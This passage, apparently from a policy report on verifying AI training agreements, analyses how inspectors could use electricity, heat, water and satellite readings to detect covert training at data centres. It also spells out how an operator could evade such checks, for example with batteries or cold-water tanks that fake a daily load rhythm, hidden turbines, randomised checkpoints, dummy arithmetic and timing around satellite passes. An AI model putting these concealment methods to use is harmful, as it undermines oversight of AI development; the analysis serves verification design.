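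The serving GPUs may be in a different data centre from the ones that update the weights. With compression, new weights could reach the serving site in under 20 seconds over an ordinary 20-gigabit link. The site's operator could then truthfully say that nothing in the building changes a model's weights, even though the site was doing most of a training run's computation. Power measurements can't settle whether that breaks an agreement, so the agreement has to specify whether rollouts count towards a training run's total operations.

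### A rhythm doesn't rule out training

An operator who expects inspectors to look for a flat load can use energy storage to add a daily rhythm to the site's meter readings. With the 92 MWh of storage calculated earlier for a 24 MW daily swing, the example site could train at a steady 88 MW while the meter reading rose to 100 MW by day and fell to 76 MW at night. Hourly electricity readings wouldn't reveal the training, but the heat leaving the building would still be steady.

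The weekend drop in load is harder to imitate with storage. Lowering the meter reading by 10 MW for two days would take 480 MWh, about five times as much as imitating the daily pattern.

The operator could create a daily rhythm without storage by slowing the training at night. Suppose the operator varies the power as a sine wave, from 100% by day to 50% at night, and computation falls in proportion. The run then averages 75% of full speed, and 10²⁶ operations on the site's H100s take 63 days instead of 47. The operator could also slow the run at weekends.

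A smaller daily dip in power would delay training less, because lowering a chip's power limit reduces its performance by a smaller percentage than its power. If the ratio that Ujeniya and colleagues measured holds across the site, a daily dip of 24 MW might lengthen the 47-day run by only about four days.

The table applies both measures to the example site, with a peak of 100 MW in every case. The time-zone row uses the marketplace's demand pattern and the linear relation between demand and power. The Alibaba row uses the average swing within a day and the average hourly pattern separately, because the peak hour varied from day to day.

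| Work at the example site | Mean power | Daily range | Load factor | Daily swing ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady training, with weather affecting cooling | 99 MW | 98–100 MW | 0.99 | 2% |
| Mixed work as steady as Alibaba's | 97 MW | 94–100 MW | 0.97 | About 3% |
| Live inference for two user groups eight hours apart | 85 MW | 70–100 MW | 0.85 | 35% |
| Live inference for one region | 75 MW | 50–100 MW | 0.75 | 67% |
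| Steady training behind a 92 MWh battery | 88 MW | 76–100 MW | 0.88 | 27% |
| Training slowed to half power at night | 75 MW | 50–100 MW | 0.75 | 67% |

Neither measure separates the training rows from the others. The slowed training run has the same values as live inference for one region. Steady training differs from an Alibaba-like mixture by a couple of percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in that fleet's estimated power.

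### How much a flat load changes the odds

Suppose 1,000 sites declare inference and 1% of them, 10 sites, are secretly training. Suppose also that 90% of the training sites have a flat load, compared with 18% of the honest ones, so flatness is five times likelier under training. An inspector would find 9 flat training sites and about 178 flat honest ones. The probability that a flat site is training is then

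9 ÷ (9 + 178) ≈ 4.8%

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by five gives the same result. A flat load makes training almost five times as likely, but more than 95% of the sites with flat loads are still not training.

The factor of five is an assumption, and the evidence above suggests that it may be falling. If batch work and agents made 45% of honest sites flat, the factor would be two and the probability about 2%. The factor would also fall if dishonest operators imitated a daily rhythm. If half as many of them had flat loads as in the first example, the factor would be 2.5 and the probability about 2.5%.

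More months of readings wouldn't help much. A site that is flat in March because it runs batches will probably be flat in April for the same reason, so the inspector can't multiply the odds by five again. The prior probability of training matters more. If other evidence had already put it at 20%, a flat load would raise it to 56%.

Estimating the factor for a particular site and setting the cadence detector's threshold both require readings from periods when someone has confirmed what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to classify chip activity from power measurements when the adversary is a well-resourced state. They think temporary access to the code could make this more feasible by providing correctly labelled examples.

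Like the cadence, a flat load is stronger evidence against a narrow declaration than against a broad one. An operator that declares only live chat for users in one country can't explain the load by batch work, users in distant time zones or most overnight agents. The inspector can then ask for hourly request counts and an explanation of why power stays high when requests fall. The operator may answer that it spreads requests over every server, which the inspector could test by asking it to concentrate them on fewer servers for a night.

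## What does measuring a site's heat add to measuring its electricity?

Heat measurements give an inspector a second way to measure the energy a site's computers use, with thermometers and flow meters instead of electrical instruments. This is useful because an operator can change what an electricity meter records. A battery can make a steady training run appear to follow a daily cycle, and a generator behind the meter can power chips without the meter recording it. But computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, whatever its source, and the site has to remove that heat or the chips will shut down.

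### The heat balance

Many large sites carry heat away in water. The water enters the computer halls cool, absorbs heat and leaves warmer. The heat it removes each second is

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

The specific heat of water is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,184 joules. If all 100 MW used at the example site went into water that warmed by 10°C, the flow would have to be

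100,000,000 W ÷ (4,184 × 10) ≈ 2,390 kg a second

or about 2.4 cubic metres. The inspector needs two thermometers and a flow meter, and doesn't need to know anything about the chips.

Outdoor transformers lose some heat directly to the air, and the chillers' compressors add heat after the water has left the halls. The pipes leaving the halls should therefore carry a little over 80 MW of heat, and the pipes from the chillers to the outdoor cooling equipment should carry closer to 100 MW.

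The halls are the better place for a heat meter, because the reading there is close to the computers' own electricity use and doesn't depend on the PUE the operator declares. If the operator overstated the PUE, the meter would record more heat than that PUE implies.

### How accurate a heat meter can be

Errors in the flow and the temperature rise both affect the result. If they are independent, they combine as

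heat error = √(flow error² + temperature error²)

with each error as a percentage of the quantity measured.

Nuclear power stations measure heat in the same way. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes laboratory tests in which an ultrasonic flow meter called Crossflow agreed with the laboratories' instruments to within those instruments' own uncertainty. US utilities cited the system when they applied to raise reactor power by 1%, so an error of about 1% in the flow is a reasonable assumption. *Reactor Core Flow Measurements during Plant Start-up using Non-Intrusive Flow Meter CROSSFLOW*, by Kanda, Sharp and colleagues, describes using the meter's sensors to measure the total coolant flow at a Canadian power reactor. The sensors clamp onto the outside of a pipe, so an inspector could add a flow meter to an existing data centre without cutting into the pipes.

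The instrument maker Sensia gives an uncertainty of 0.55°C for the temperature difference across a reactor's coolant loop. The table combines this with a 1% flow error, and also shows the result for an assumed uncertainty of 0.1°C.

| Temperature rise | Error in the rise | Heat error | Error on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 0.55°C | 11% | 11 MW |
| 10°C | 0.55°C | 5.6% | 5.6 MW |
| 20°C | 0.55°C | 2.9% | 2.9 MW |
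| 10°C | 0.1°C | 1.4% | 1.4 MW |

Temperature measurement is the main source of error because the water in a data centre warms by only a few degrees. An error of 0.55°C is a much larger share of that rise than it is in a typical power reactor, where the coolant warms by about 30°C and the same error is less than 2% of the rise.

Part of the temperature error is a constant offset between the two thermometers. Averaging over a month doesn't reduce this offset, but swapping the thermometers between the pipes does, because an offset that raised the first reading of the temperature difference lowers the second by the same amount. An uncorrected 5.6 MW offset would add up to 49 GWh in a year, slightly more than the 45 GWh that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs on fully utilised H100s.

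The coolant is another source of error. Many liquid-cooled systems use water mixed with glycol, which prevents freezing and bacterial growth. A mixture with a quarter glycol absorbs about 5% less heat per kilogram than pure water. If an operator declared this mixture but ran pure water, the inspector's heat reading would be about 5% too low, so the inspector should sample the coolant.

Billing-grade electricity meters are usually accurate to within about half a percent, so heat is a less accurate measure of a site's total energy use. Measuring heat is still useful because cheating on that measurement takes different equipment from cheating on the electricity meter.

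### What a second reading catches

Suppose the operator hides a 20 MW gas turbine behind the meter and uses it to run about 12,500 extra H100s. The electricity meter still reads 100 MW, which implies that the computers draw 80 MW. The extra computers add 16 MW of heat, so the water leaving the halls carries about 96 MW. That 16 MW gap is three times the error of the 0.55°C thermometers and about 12 times that of the 0.1°C pair.

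The turbine's own waste heat doesn't affect this measurement because it leaves through the exhaust and never enters the halls' cooling water. At 35% efficiency, the turbine would burn 57 MW of gas and lose 37 MW of that as exhaust heat.

A cable that bypasses the electricity meter would produce the same discrepancy. If the inspector investigates only gaps of at least twice the measurement error, the smallest number of hidden H100s they could detect at the example site is about 1,800 with the better thermometers and about 7,000 with the others.

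The electricity meter already records the power used by undeclared chips if they run on metered power, but it doesn't show where the chips are. A heat meter on each hall would show which hall they are in. If an operator says that a hall is empty or contains only storage servers, several megawatts of heat from it would need an explanation.

The operator could try to bypass the heat meter too, by giving the hidden chips their own cooling system. This would be harder to conceal than a power cable, because the system has to move a large volume of water or air and the heat still has to leave the site somewhere. Delivering 10 MW at 20,000 volts takes about 290 amps, which a set of buried cables can carry. Removing 10 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes 240 kg of water a second, enough to fill a pipe 40 cm wide at an ordinary flow speed. Removing it with air that warms by the same amount takes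 more than 800 cubic metres of air a second.

Heat measurements can't show what kind of computation the chips did, because a joule used for training warms the water as much as a joule used for inference. Converting joules into operations is also as uncertain for heat as for electricity. Heat measurements don't help much with the limit on covert computation either. If each accelerator draws 700 W, an error of 1.4% is about 10 W per chip, which is too large to determine the overhead precisely.

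### Lag and stored cold

Heat readings also contain much less detail about timing. Heat takes a while to pass from the chip into the coolant, and the water then mixes as it flows through pumps, tanks and heat exchangers. Suppose the loop's water mixes thoroughly and takes five minutes to replace itself. The loop then acts like the first-order filters used for smoothing, with a time constant of 300 seconds, and shrinks a 1 Hz swing by a factor of

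2π × 300 ≈ 1,900

Without mixing, the example site's 24 MW swing would change the water temperature by 2.4°C at a flow of 2,390 kg a second. Mixing reduces that change to about 0.001°C, far below the error of either pair of thermometers. A heat meter therefore can't detect the training cadence, even at a site with no smoothing equipment. It can measure averages over an hour or more, but it has to record flow and temperature together because cooling systems often pump faster when the load rises.

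Operators can delay the release of a site's heat with a tank of chilled water. Chillers cool the water when electricity is cheap or the weather is cool, and the tank absorbs the computers' heat later. Tanks also keep the chips cool during a power cut until the chillers restart. Song and colleagues list cooling systems, batteries and the scheduling of computing work as ways to make a data centre's load more flexible for the grid.

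A dishonest operator could use such a tank to give the site's outgoing heat a false daily rhythm, as a battery does for its electricity. The 24 MW daily swing needed 92 MWh of storage, which is 331 billion joules. At a temperature difference of 10°C, holding that much heat takes

331,000,000,000 ÷ (4,184 × 10) ≈ 7.9 million kg

of water, or about 7,900 cubic metres. This would fill a tank 20 metres tall and 22 metres wide, which an inspector on the site could hardly miss. Ice is more compact because melting absorbs a lot of heat, and about 1,000 tonnes would be enough.

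If the inspector measures heat between the halls and the tank, the tank doesn't affect the readings, because it shifts the time at which heat leaves the site but not the time at which heat leaves the computers. Like a battery of the same capacity, the tank also barely changes a monthly total.

### Air, evaporation and reused heat

How well an inspector can measure heat depends on the cooling system. Liquid cooling, which Song and colleagues describe as a growing trend, is the most convenient to measure because coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips and returns in a pipe. A meter on the liquid loop alone would miss heat from other parts of the server, such as its power supplies, which fans usually still cool.

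In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the servers and then over coils of chilled water, so the inspector can still measure the water. Some sites instead blow outside air through the building and out again. Removing 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 10°C would take about 8,300 cubic metres of air a second, which would leave through many openings. The inspector would have to measure the air's speed and temperature at each opening, or estimate the total from a sample of them.

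Measuring outdoors is difficult for the same reason. A team led by David Sailor at Arizona State University drove temperature sensors around data centres in Phoenix between June and October 2025. According to Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees*, air left the sites' cooling equipment 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) hotter than the surrounding air. At the example site, that range corresponds to a total airflow of 6,000 to 11,000 cubic metres a second. An inspector who measured only the temperature could therefore be wrong about the heat by almost a factor of two.

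Evaporative cooling leaves a record on the water bill. A cooling tower sprays warm water through moving air, and the part that evaporates carries away about 2.45 million joules per kilogram. If all of the example site's heat left this way, the towers would evaporate

100,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 41 kg a second

or about 3,500 tonnes a day. The site would have to buy more than that, because operators regularly drain some of the water to stop minerals building up. If they drain one tonne for every four that evaporate, the site needs about 4,400 tonnes a day.

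Water use is only a rough guide to heat. In cold weather, a cooling tower evaporates less water because more of the heat warms the passing air. In hot, dry weather, it can evaporate more water than the computers' heat requires because it also cools the incoming air. Sites with dry coolers evaporate almost no water. A site that uses little water may therefore still be running, but an unexplained rise in water use at a site with evaporative towers is a good reason to investigate.

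Weather affects the heat leaving the halls much less than it affects the cooling equipment's power use. On a cool night, the chillers' compressors may use little or no power, so the site's electricity reading and total heat output both fall, while the computers' heat output stays almost the same.

Some sites sell their heat to a district heating network. The buyer usually meters what it receives, which gives the inspector a reading from someone other than the operator. But a heat pump often raises the water's temperature first, and the electricity it uses adds to the heat sold. If the pump delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity, the buyer receives 13.3 MW when the computers produce 10 MW. An inspector who measured only at the cooling towers would get too low a figure, because they would miss the heat that was sold. Metering at the halls avoids both errors.

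### Heat as evidence at nuclear reactors

Nuclear inspectors already use heat in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't use civilian nuclear facilities to make weapons material. Research reactors are a concern because uranium-238 turns into plutonium after absorbing neutrons. The fission that supplies the neutrons also releases heat, so a reactor can't make a lot of plutonium without producing a lot of heat.

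The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which measures the temperature and flow of the water in a research reactor's primary cooling loop to calculate the reactor's power and total energy. Inspectors compare the result with the declared power and judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of weapons material. Radiation is a less convenient measure because operators often rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it.

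Fishman (2024) sets out the heat balance for a 5 MW research reactor at McMaster University in Canada, and the same calculation applies to a data centre. With the water warming by 10°C, such a reactor would need about 120 kg of water a second, a twentieth of the flow at the example site.

Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, report that the IAEA uses its own thermocouples and acoustic flow meters and seals the monitors to reveal tampering. In 2016, it monitored only a limited number of high-power reactors this way. The readings set an upper limit on plutonium production. By 2019, the agency was also using them to plan how often inspectors need to visit, based on how much plutonium a reactor makes (IAEA, *Verifying the Research*).

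The IAEA installs monitors mainly at reactors of 25 MW or more. Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, explain that this is the minimum power at which a reactor could make one "significant quantity" of plutonium in a year, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. For plutonium the IAEA sets that quantity at 8 kg, so the threshold implies a maximum yield of

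8,000 g ÷ (25 MW × 365 days) ≈ 0.9 g per megawatt-day

This turns measured energy into an upper limit on what the facility could have produced, as the lowest plausible energy per operation does for a data centre.

The comparison holds in several other ways. The instruments sit on pipes and reveal very little about what the facility is working on. They also miss small violations. Many small reactors rely on natural convection and have no pumped loop to measure, and Curtis and colleagues say small samples of uranium placed in or around the core to make plutonium would be difficult to detect. But the monitor can detect an operator who shuts the reactor down early and often to get plutonium better suited to weapons, because the heat readings then depart from the normal pattern.

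The comparison with plutonium production fails in at least four ways. The most serious is that physics keeps the maximum plutonium a reactor can make per megawatt-day within narrow limits, while the energy needed for a given number of operations fell by a factor of more than 20 between H100s using 16-bit formats and Rubin chips using 4-bit formats. A megawatt threshold that made sense for one generation of chips could therefore be far too high for the next.

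Heat also tracks the prohibited activity more closely at a reactor than at a data centre. A reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium whenever it runs, but a data centre can run at full power for a year without doing any training. Inspectors can also look for plutonium directly, by counting fuel assemblies and taking swabs in the shielded rooms where operators handle irradiated material. A training run, by contrast, produces a file, which the operator can copy or delete.

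A reactor makes its own heat, so measuring the coolant is one of the few ways to determine its power. A data centre gets most of its energy through cables, and an electricity meter measures that energy more accurately than a heat meter does. The heat meter is useful for checking whether the electricity meter has missed anything, and this check has to justify the heat meter's cost. Curtis and colleagues concluded that cost would probably discourage the IAEA from extending this kind of monitoring to smaller reactors and the other facilities they considered. A 100 MW data centre costs billions of dollars, so a few flow meters would add very little to the total, though they would still need maintenance and secure data links.

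### Estimating power from cooling equipment

An inspector with no access to the site can still look at its cooling equipment, which is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research organisation estimates the power of data centres from satellite and aerial images. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. The analysts then calculate

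computer power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch multiplies the result by a peak PUE to get the power of the whole site. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures agree closely, but both are estimates of the towers' capacity, not of how much heat they remove on a given day.

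Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate from Epoch's model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In two cases with a known capacity, the estimates were nearly perfect. In cases with another reference value, such as power calculated from the number of chips, the estimates were 77 to 118% of that value. Epoch had tuned the model using these reference values, though, so they aren't an independent test. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of computer power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the example site's 80 MW of computers, that gives a range of 57 to 112 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of computer power for the whole Omaha site. The same factor gives a range of about 170 to 330 MW there, although the 237 MW estimate also draws on regulatory filings and data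 on chips.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for standard Amazon data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, even though one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Comparing sources helps, as at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch had six estimates for each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

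An inspector who accuses a state of a violation would also need a method that the state's own experts could repeat. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't describe the image analysis in detail, and that a similar model from the firm SemiAnalysis is available only to those who buy it.

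Epoch estimates a site's power use from newly installed cooling equipment, with wide error bars, but the equipment is better evidence of how much power the site could use. Designers size cooling for the hottest days and add spare units in case some fail. The equipment may also stand idle for months until the chips arrive, so a site running at 20 MW can have the same fans as one running at 100 MW.

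Installed cooling capacity can still set an upper limit on a site's power. Reid and colleagues make the same argument about reactors. Many reactors can safely run above their official rating, but they need more coolant flow and larger heat exchangers to do it, so inspectors can look for unexplained spare capacity. If an operator declares a 100 MW data centre and builds cooling for 250 MW, the inspector should ask why. Cooling capacity below the declared power would also be odd, and might mean some heat leaves by a route the images don't show, such as a river or a heating network.

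Baker and colleagues describe satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main verification methods, which seems right for a site that inspectors can enter. Images are more valuable for finding undeclared sites. But Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% range: 30 to 79%) and says it may be missing many sites under 100 MW.

### Measuring heat from orbit

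A thermal infrared camera on a satellite records radiation from warm surfaces, so it could in principle distinguish a running site from an idle one. Current public instruments are coarse. According to NASA ARSET's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026), the ECOSTRESS instrument on the International Space Station has pixels 70 metres wide and observes a place every three to five days at varying times of day. NASA gives its coverage as 52° north to 52° south, which leaves out the Nordic countries. Clouds also block the view.

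Landsat satellites' thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres. Standard processing converts them to 30-metre pixels, but this adds no detail. An investigation by the news outlet Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, used 25 years of Landsat data to show that a data centre of at most 12 MW was warmer than its surroundings.

It is hard to estimate a site's heat output in megawatts from a warm patch in an infrared image. Most of a data centre's heat leaves in hot air or water vapour, and these infrared cameras work at wavelengths that pass through air easily, so they mainly record the roof and the ground. Near 27°C, a surface that warms by one degree radiates about 6 watts more per square metre. If the example site covers 20 hectares and all of it warms by one degree, the extra radiation is about 1.2 MW, or just over 1% of the site's heat. A one-degree error in the temperature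 measurement could be as large as that whole signal. To estimate the other 99% of the heat, the inspector would also need to know how the cooling system works and how windy it was.

Sunlight also complicates heat measurements. Spread over 20 hectares, 100 MW of heat is 500 watts per square metre, while the midday sun can deliver about 1,000. Network World's *No joke* (2026) reports, for example, that a 2026 preprint on the "data heat island effect" found that land surface temperature rose by an average of 2°C after AI data centres began operating, with an effect up to an estimated 10 km away. The blogger Masley objects that the warming almost certainly comes from the buildings, since any large building changes the surface temperature of the land it replaces. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the building's effect from the computers' heat if construction and the start of operations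 both fall between the images. Comparing the finished building with its computers off and on would be a fairer test, preferably at night, when sunlight doesn't interfere directly.

Sites that discharge warm water into a river or the sea may be easier to observe, because the heat stays near the surface for a while. *ECOSTRESS Aquatic Applications* (Longenecker, Meiseles and colleagues) lists detecting warm discharge from coastal power plants among the instrument's uses. But a large nuclear plant releases around 2,000 MW of heat, about 20 times as much as the example site, so a data centre's plume might be too small to detect with 70-metre pixels.

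Reid and colleagues expected that commercial satellite images of research reactors might show only whether a reactor was running when the picture was taken. Infrared images of data centres may have a similar limit for now. They could still help to enforce an agreement to switch a site off, because a roof that stayed warm on winter nights would be suspicious. But satellites leave gaps of several days, and an operator who knows the space station's orbit can predict when ECOSTRESS will next pass overhead. Drones can get much closer, and Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from them to determine whether a site has started operating.

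## Do checkpoints, failures and restarts stay visible?

Besides the once-a-second cadence, a large training run has slower changes in power draw. Thousands of chips change their draw together whenever the run starts, pauses to save its state, fails, restarts or ends. These changes often last minutes, so equipment that smooths a site's load only to protect the grid should leave most of them visible, though newer training software is making them smaller.

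### From start-up to shutdown

Power jumps at the start of a run, as chips that were nearly idle all start computing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, lists the start and end of a job among the events that can change a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) assumes a site can start up within 15 minutes.

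The run saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. In the simplest arrangement, every chip waits while the model's weights and the optimizer's state are written to storage. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a write takes between 30 seconds and three minutes, that writes are typically 20 minutes apart, and that power falls by 60% from its usual busy level. *EasyRider* gives a deeper fall of 80 to 95% for large clusters, within a fraction of a second.

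*Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (Ma, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a shallower drop, measured on a cluster of 2,336 A100s. Power fell during checkpoints from about 0.45 MW to below 0.3 MW, a drop of at least a third. But 0.45 MW is only about 190 W per chip, less than half of what an A100 can draw, so some of the cluster may not have been part of the run.

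Operators also save unscheduled checkpoints to suspend a job, cut power or reassign chips, according to *Data Center Load Accommodation under QoS and Checkpoint-Induced Frequency Security Constraints* (2026).

Much less information is available about evaluation pauses, when developers stop training to test the model on data it hasn't trained on. The chips still run the model during a test, so power probably falls less than during a checkpoint. But the chips exchange no gradients, and the training cadence stops. Developers can avoid the pause by testing a saved checkpoint on other machines.

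Hardware failures cause the longest stops. In a fully synchronous run, one broken chip can halt all the others. The operator's software has to detect the fault, replace the machine, reconnect the chips and load the last checkpoint. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that reconnecting can take up to 1,000 seconds with 2,048 chips, and loading the checkpoint takes tens of seconds more. The run then repeats the work it had done after that checkpoint. Repeated work looks the same as new work on a meter, so the visible gap ends before the run has caught up.

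When the run ends, power falls and stays low until the operator gives the chips another job.

### What happened during Llama 3

According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta published unusually detailed figures for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which it trained on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance and updates. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

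The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so everything else took less than 130 hours, or less than 17 minutes per interruption. The average stop was even shorter, because that time also includes repeated work and probably checkpoint waits.

Latif and colleagues measured 7.9 kW per server. At that power, the run's 2,048 servers would have drawn about 16 MW, so a swing on the order of tens of megawatts must have involved nearly all of them.

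If chips fail independently, doubling the number of chips in a run doubles how often it fails. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a run on all 62,700 H100s at the example site would fail about every 50 minutes. Failure rates differ a lot between runs, though. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's 1,024-chip jobs. At the same rate per chip, a run with 16,384 chips, the size of the Llama 3 run, would fail every half hour, about six times as often as Llama 3 did.

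### How often to save

Saving more often costs more time, but saving less often means losing more work at each failure. Call the write time C, the mean time between failures M and the time between checkpoints T. Writing takes up a share C ÷ T of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it wastes T ÷ 2 of work, and failures waste a share T ÷ 2M overall. The total is smallest when

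T = √(2 × C × M)

which engineers often call Young's formula. With a 30-second write and a failure every 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds), it gives

√(2 × 30 × 11,160) ≈ 818 seconds

or about 14 minutes. Writing and repeated work then each take about 3.7% of the time, for a total loss of 7.3%. With a failure every 50 minutes, the best spacing would be about seven minutes.

An operator can space checkpoints irregularly with little loss of throughput, which makes them harder for an inspector to recognise by their timing. Halving or doubling the spacing raises the total loss from 7.3% to 9.2%, so an operator could vary the interval at random between 7 and 27 minutes and lose less than two additional percentage points of throughput. Moving checkpoints may also become common for reasons other than concealment. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes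 a scheme in which each checkpoint has a window of permitted times and the data center's operator tells the grid operator about these windows in advance.

### What newer software has changed

Many training systems now save checkpoints asynchronously. The chips copy out their state and resume computing while the system writes the copy to storage, so the full pause in computing shortens or disappears.

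Copying checkpoints still slows training. In tests for *FFTrainer*, frequent background checkpointing made each iteration seven times longer because the copying competed for the connection between the chips and the rest of the server. An inspector might then see a short period of slow iterations and lower average power instead of a clean dip. *TierCheck* (2026) likewise reports that DataStates-LLM, an asynchronous system, still stalls training because it saves the model in a few large pieces.

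If the pause fell from 30 seconds to one second, checkpoints would be 2.5 minutes apart under the spacing rule. The dips would be more frequent but much easier to smooth, and the total loss would fall to 1.3%.

Recovery is getting faster too. In *TierCheck*'s tests on models with 40 billion parameters, DataStates-LLM took 34 to 36 seconds to recover, split about equally between loading the checkpoint and repeating lost work. *TierCheck*'s own method recovered in less time than the older systems spent repeating lost work. These times cover only the software's part of a recovery, so finding and replacing a broken machine would add to them.

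The largest change is that one failure no longer has to stop the whole run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) divides the chips into groups called replicas. When a chip fails, only its replica stops to recover while the others keep training. On about 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. If a run at the example site had 20 replicas, a failure would lower the run's power by about 3 MW instead of 60 MW.

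Even without that design, good recovery software leaves little idle time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept a 9,600-chip cluster doing useful training 97% of the time over three months. Developers make these improvements to finish training sooner, so the evidence will get weaker even if no one tries to hide anything.

### How much smoothing removes

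The Stanford rack battery shrinks a 1 Hz swing 63 times, but it barely reduces a checkpoint dip. If the load drops for a time t, a first-order filter with time constant τ passes on a share

1 − e^(−t ÷ τ)

of the full drop. The table applies this to the example site, with the battery's time constant of 10 seconds and a 60 MW drop for a complete stop, and adds the storage needed to hide each event.

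| Event | Drop in load | Duration | Drop left by the rack battery | Storage to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief pause to copy a checkpoint | 60 MW | 1 second | 6 MW | 17 kWh |
| Checkpoint with all chips waiting | 60 MW | 30 seconds | 57 MW | 0.5 MWh |
| Slow checkpoint | 60 MW | 3 minutes | 60 MW | 3 MWh |
| Failure of one replica in 20 | 3 MW | 17 minutes | 3 MW | 0.85 MWh |
| Failure that stops the whole run | 60 MW | 17 minutes | 60 MW | 17 MWh |
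| Slow restart | 60 MW | 30 minutes | 60 MW | 30 MWh |
| End of the run | 60 MW | Permanent | 60 MW | Can only delay it |

A site that must obey Alberta's ramp limit would hide more of the short events. Its power draw could fall by only 5 MW during a 30-second checkpoint, but a failure lasting more than six minutes would still show the full drop in power.

The jump in power at start-up may also exceed what the smoothing equipment can handle. When Ko and colleagues simulated a battery and a supercapacitor, the supercapacitor reached its power limit as the load ramped up, so part of the jump reached the grid.

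An operator could already own more storage than smoothing requires. At its maximum discharge rate, the battery in the *EasyRider* prototype empties in 25 minutes. If that rate matches the prototype's 10 kW rating, 80 MW of racks built the same way would store about 33 MWh. Batteries kept half full could then absorb a 60 MW drop for 17 minutes, if the operator changed the battery controls. But the designers deliberately oversized this battery, so a commercial version might hold much less.

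### Filling the gap with other work

An operator can keep power use up during a pause in training by running other work instead of storing energy. Ma and colleagues simulated this for a 50 MW data centre cut off from the main grid, where sudden changes in load disturb the frequency. Their software starts extra inference tasks about five seconds before a checkpoint, adjusts their size while training is paused and stops them as training resumes. For dips of about 1 to 3 MW lasting 90 to 150 seconds, it reduced the energy the site's battery had to absorb by 90 to 100%, but it also cut off 3.5 to 4.8% of inference requests before they finished.

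The method needs many lightly used chips. The simulated site had 16,304 available for extra inference, and they began to run short when power dips reached about 3 MW. At that ratio, spare inference chips at the example site could cover the checkpoints of a run using about a sixth of the site's accelerators, but not one using most of them.

The training chips can also fill the gap by running dummy arithmetic, as Meta's smoothing software does. With 30-second checkpoints every 14 minutes, this would add about 2 MW to the example site's average draw. If a run loses less than 10% of its time, as Llama 3 did, keeping up 60 MW through every interruption, including failures, would add less than 6 MW on average, or 6% of the site's electricity. *EasyRider* says that rack sensors can take up to a second to report a change, so the operator would also need about 17 kWh of storage to cover the delay.

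A state that wants to hide a training run could probably afford to fill the gaps in training with dummy arithmetic, but it would be hard to do perfectly. Servers can't run dummy arithmetic while they restart, and a network or software fault that stops the training may also disable the program that fills the gaps.

### What a serving site does differently

At Llama 3's failure rate, the example site would have a failure about every 50 minutes, whether it was used for training or inference. But copies of a model that serve users don't wait for each other. If one H100 server breaks during inference, other servers can take over its requests and the site loses only about 10 kW of its 100 MW draw, whereas the same fault in a synchronous training run could lower the draw by 60 MW.

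Some innocent events affect a whole inference site at once. *EasyRider* describes a transmission fault in July 2024 that made 1.5 GW of data centres in Northern Virginia disconnect together. An inspector can identify a grid fault like this from grid records and what happened at neighbouring sites. A software error, a sudden loss of network traffic or the end of a large offline batch would be harder to check without the operator's records.

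Smaller changes are much less informative. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, ordinary jobs start and finish throughout the day and use up to 256 servers each. A 256-server job draws about 2 MW on H100 servers, nearly as much as a single replica in the 20-replica example. At a site allowed to run small training jobs, an inspector would struggle to tell the end of a small job from the failure of part of a large hidden run.

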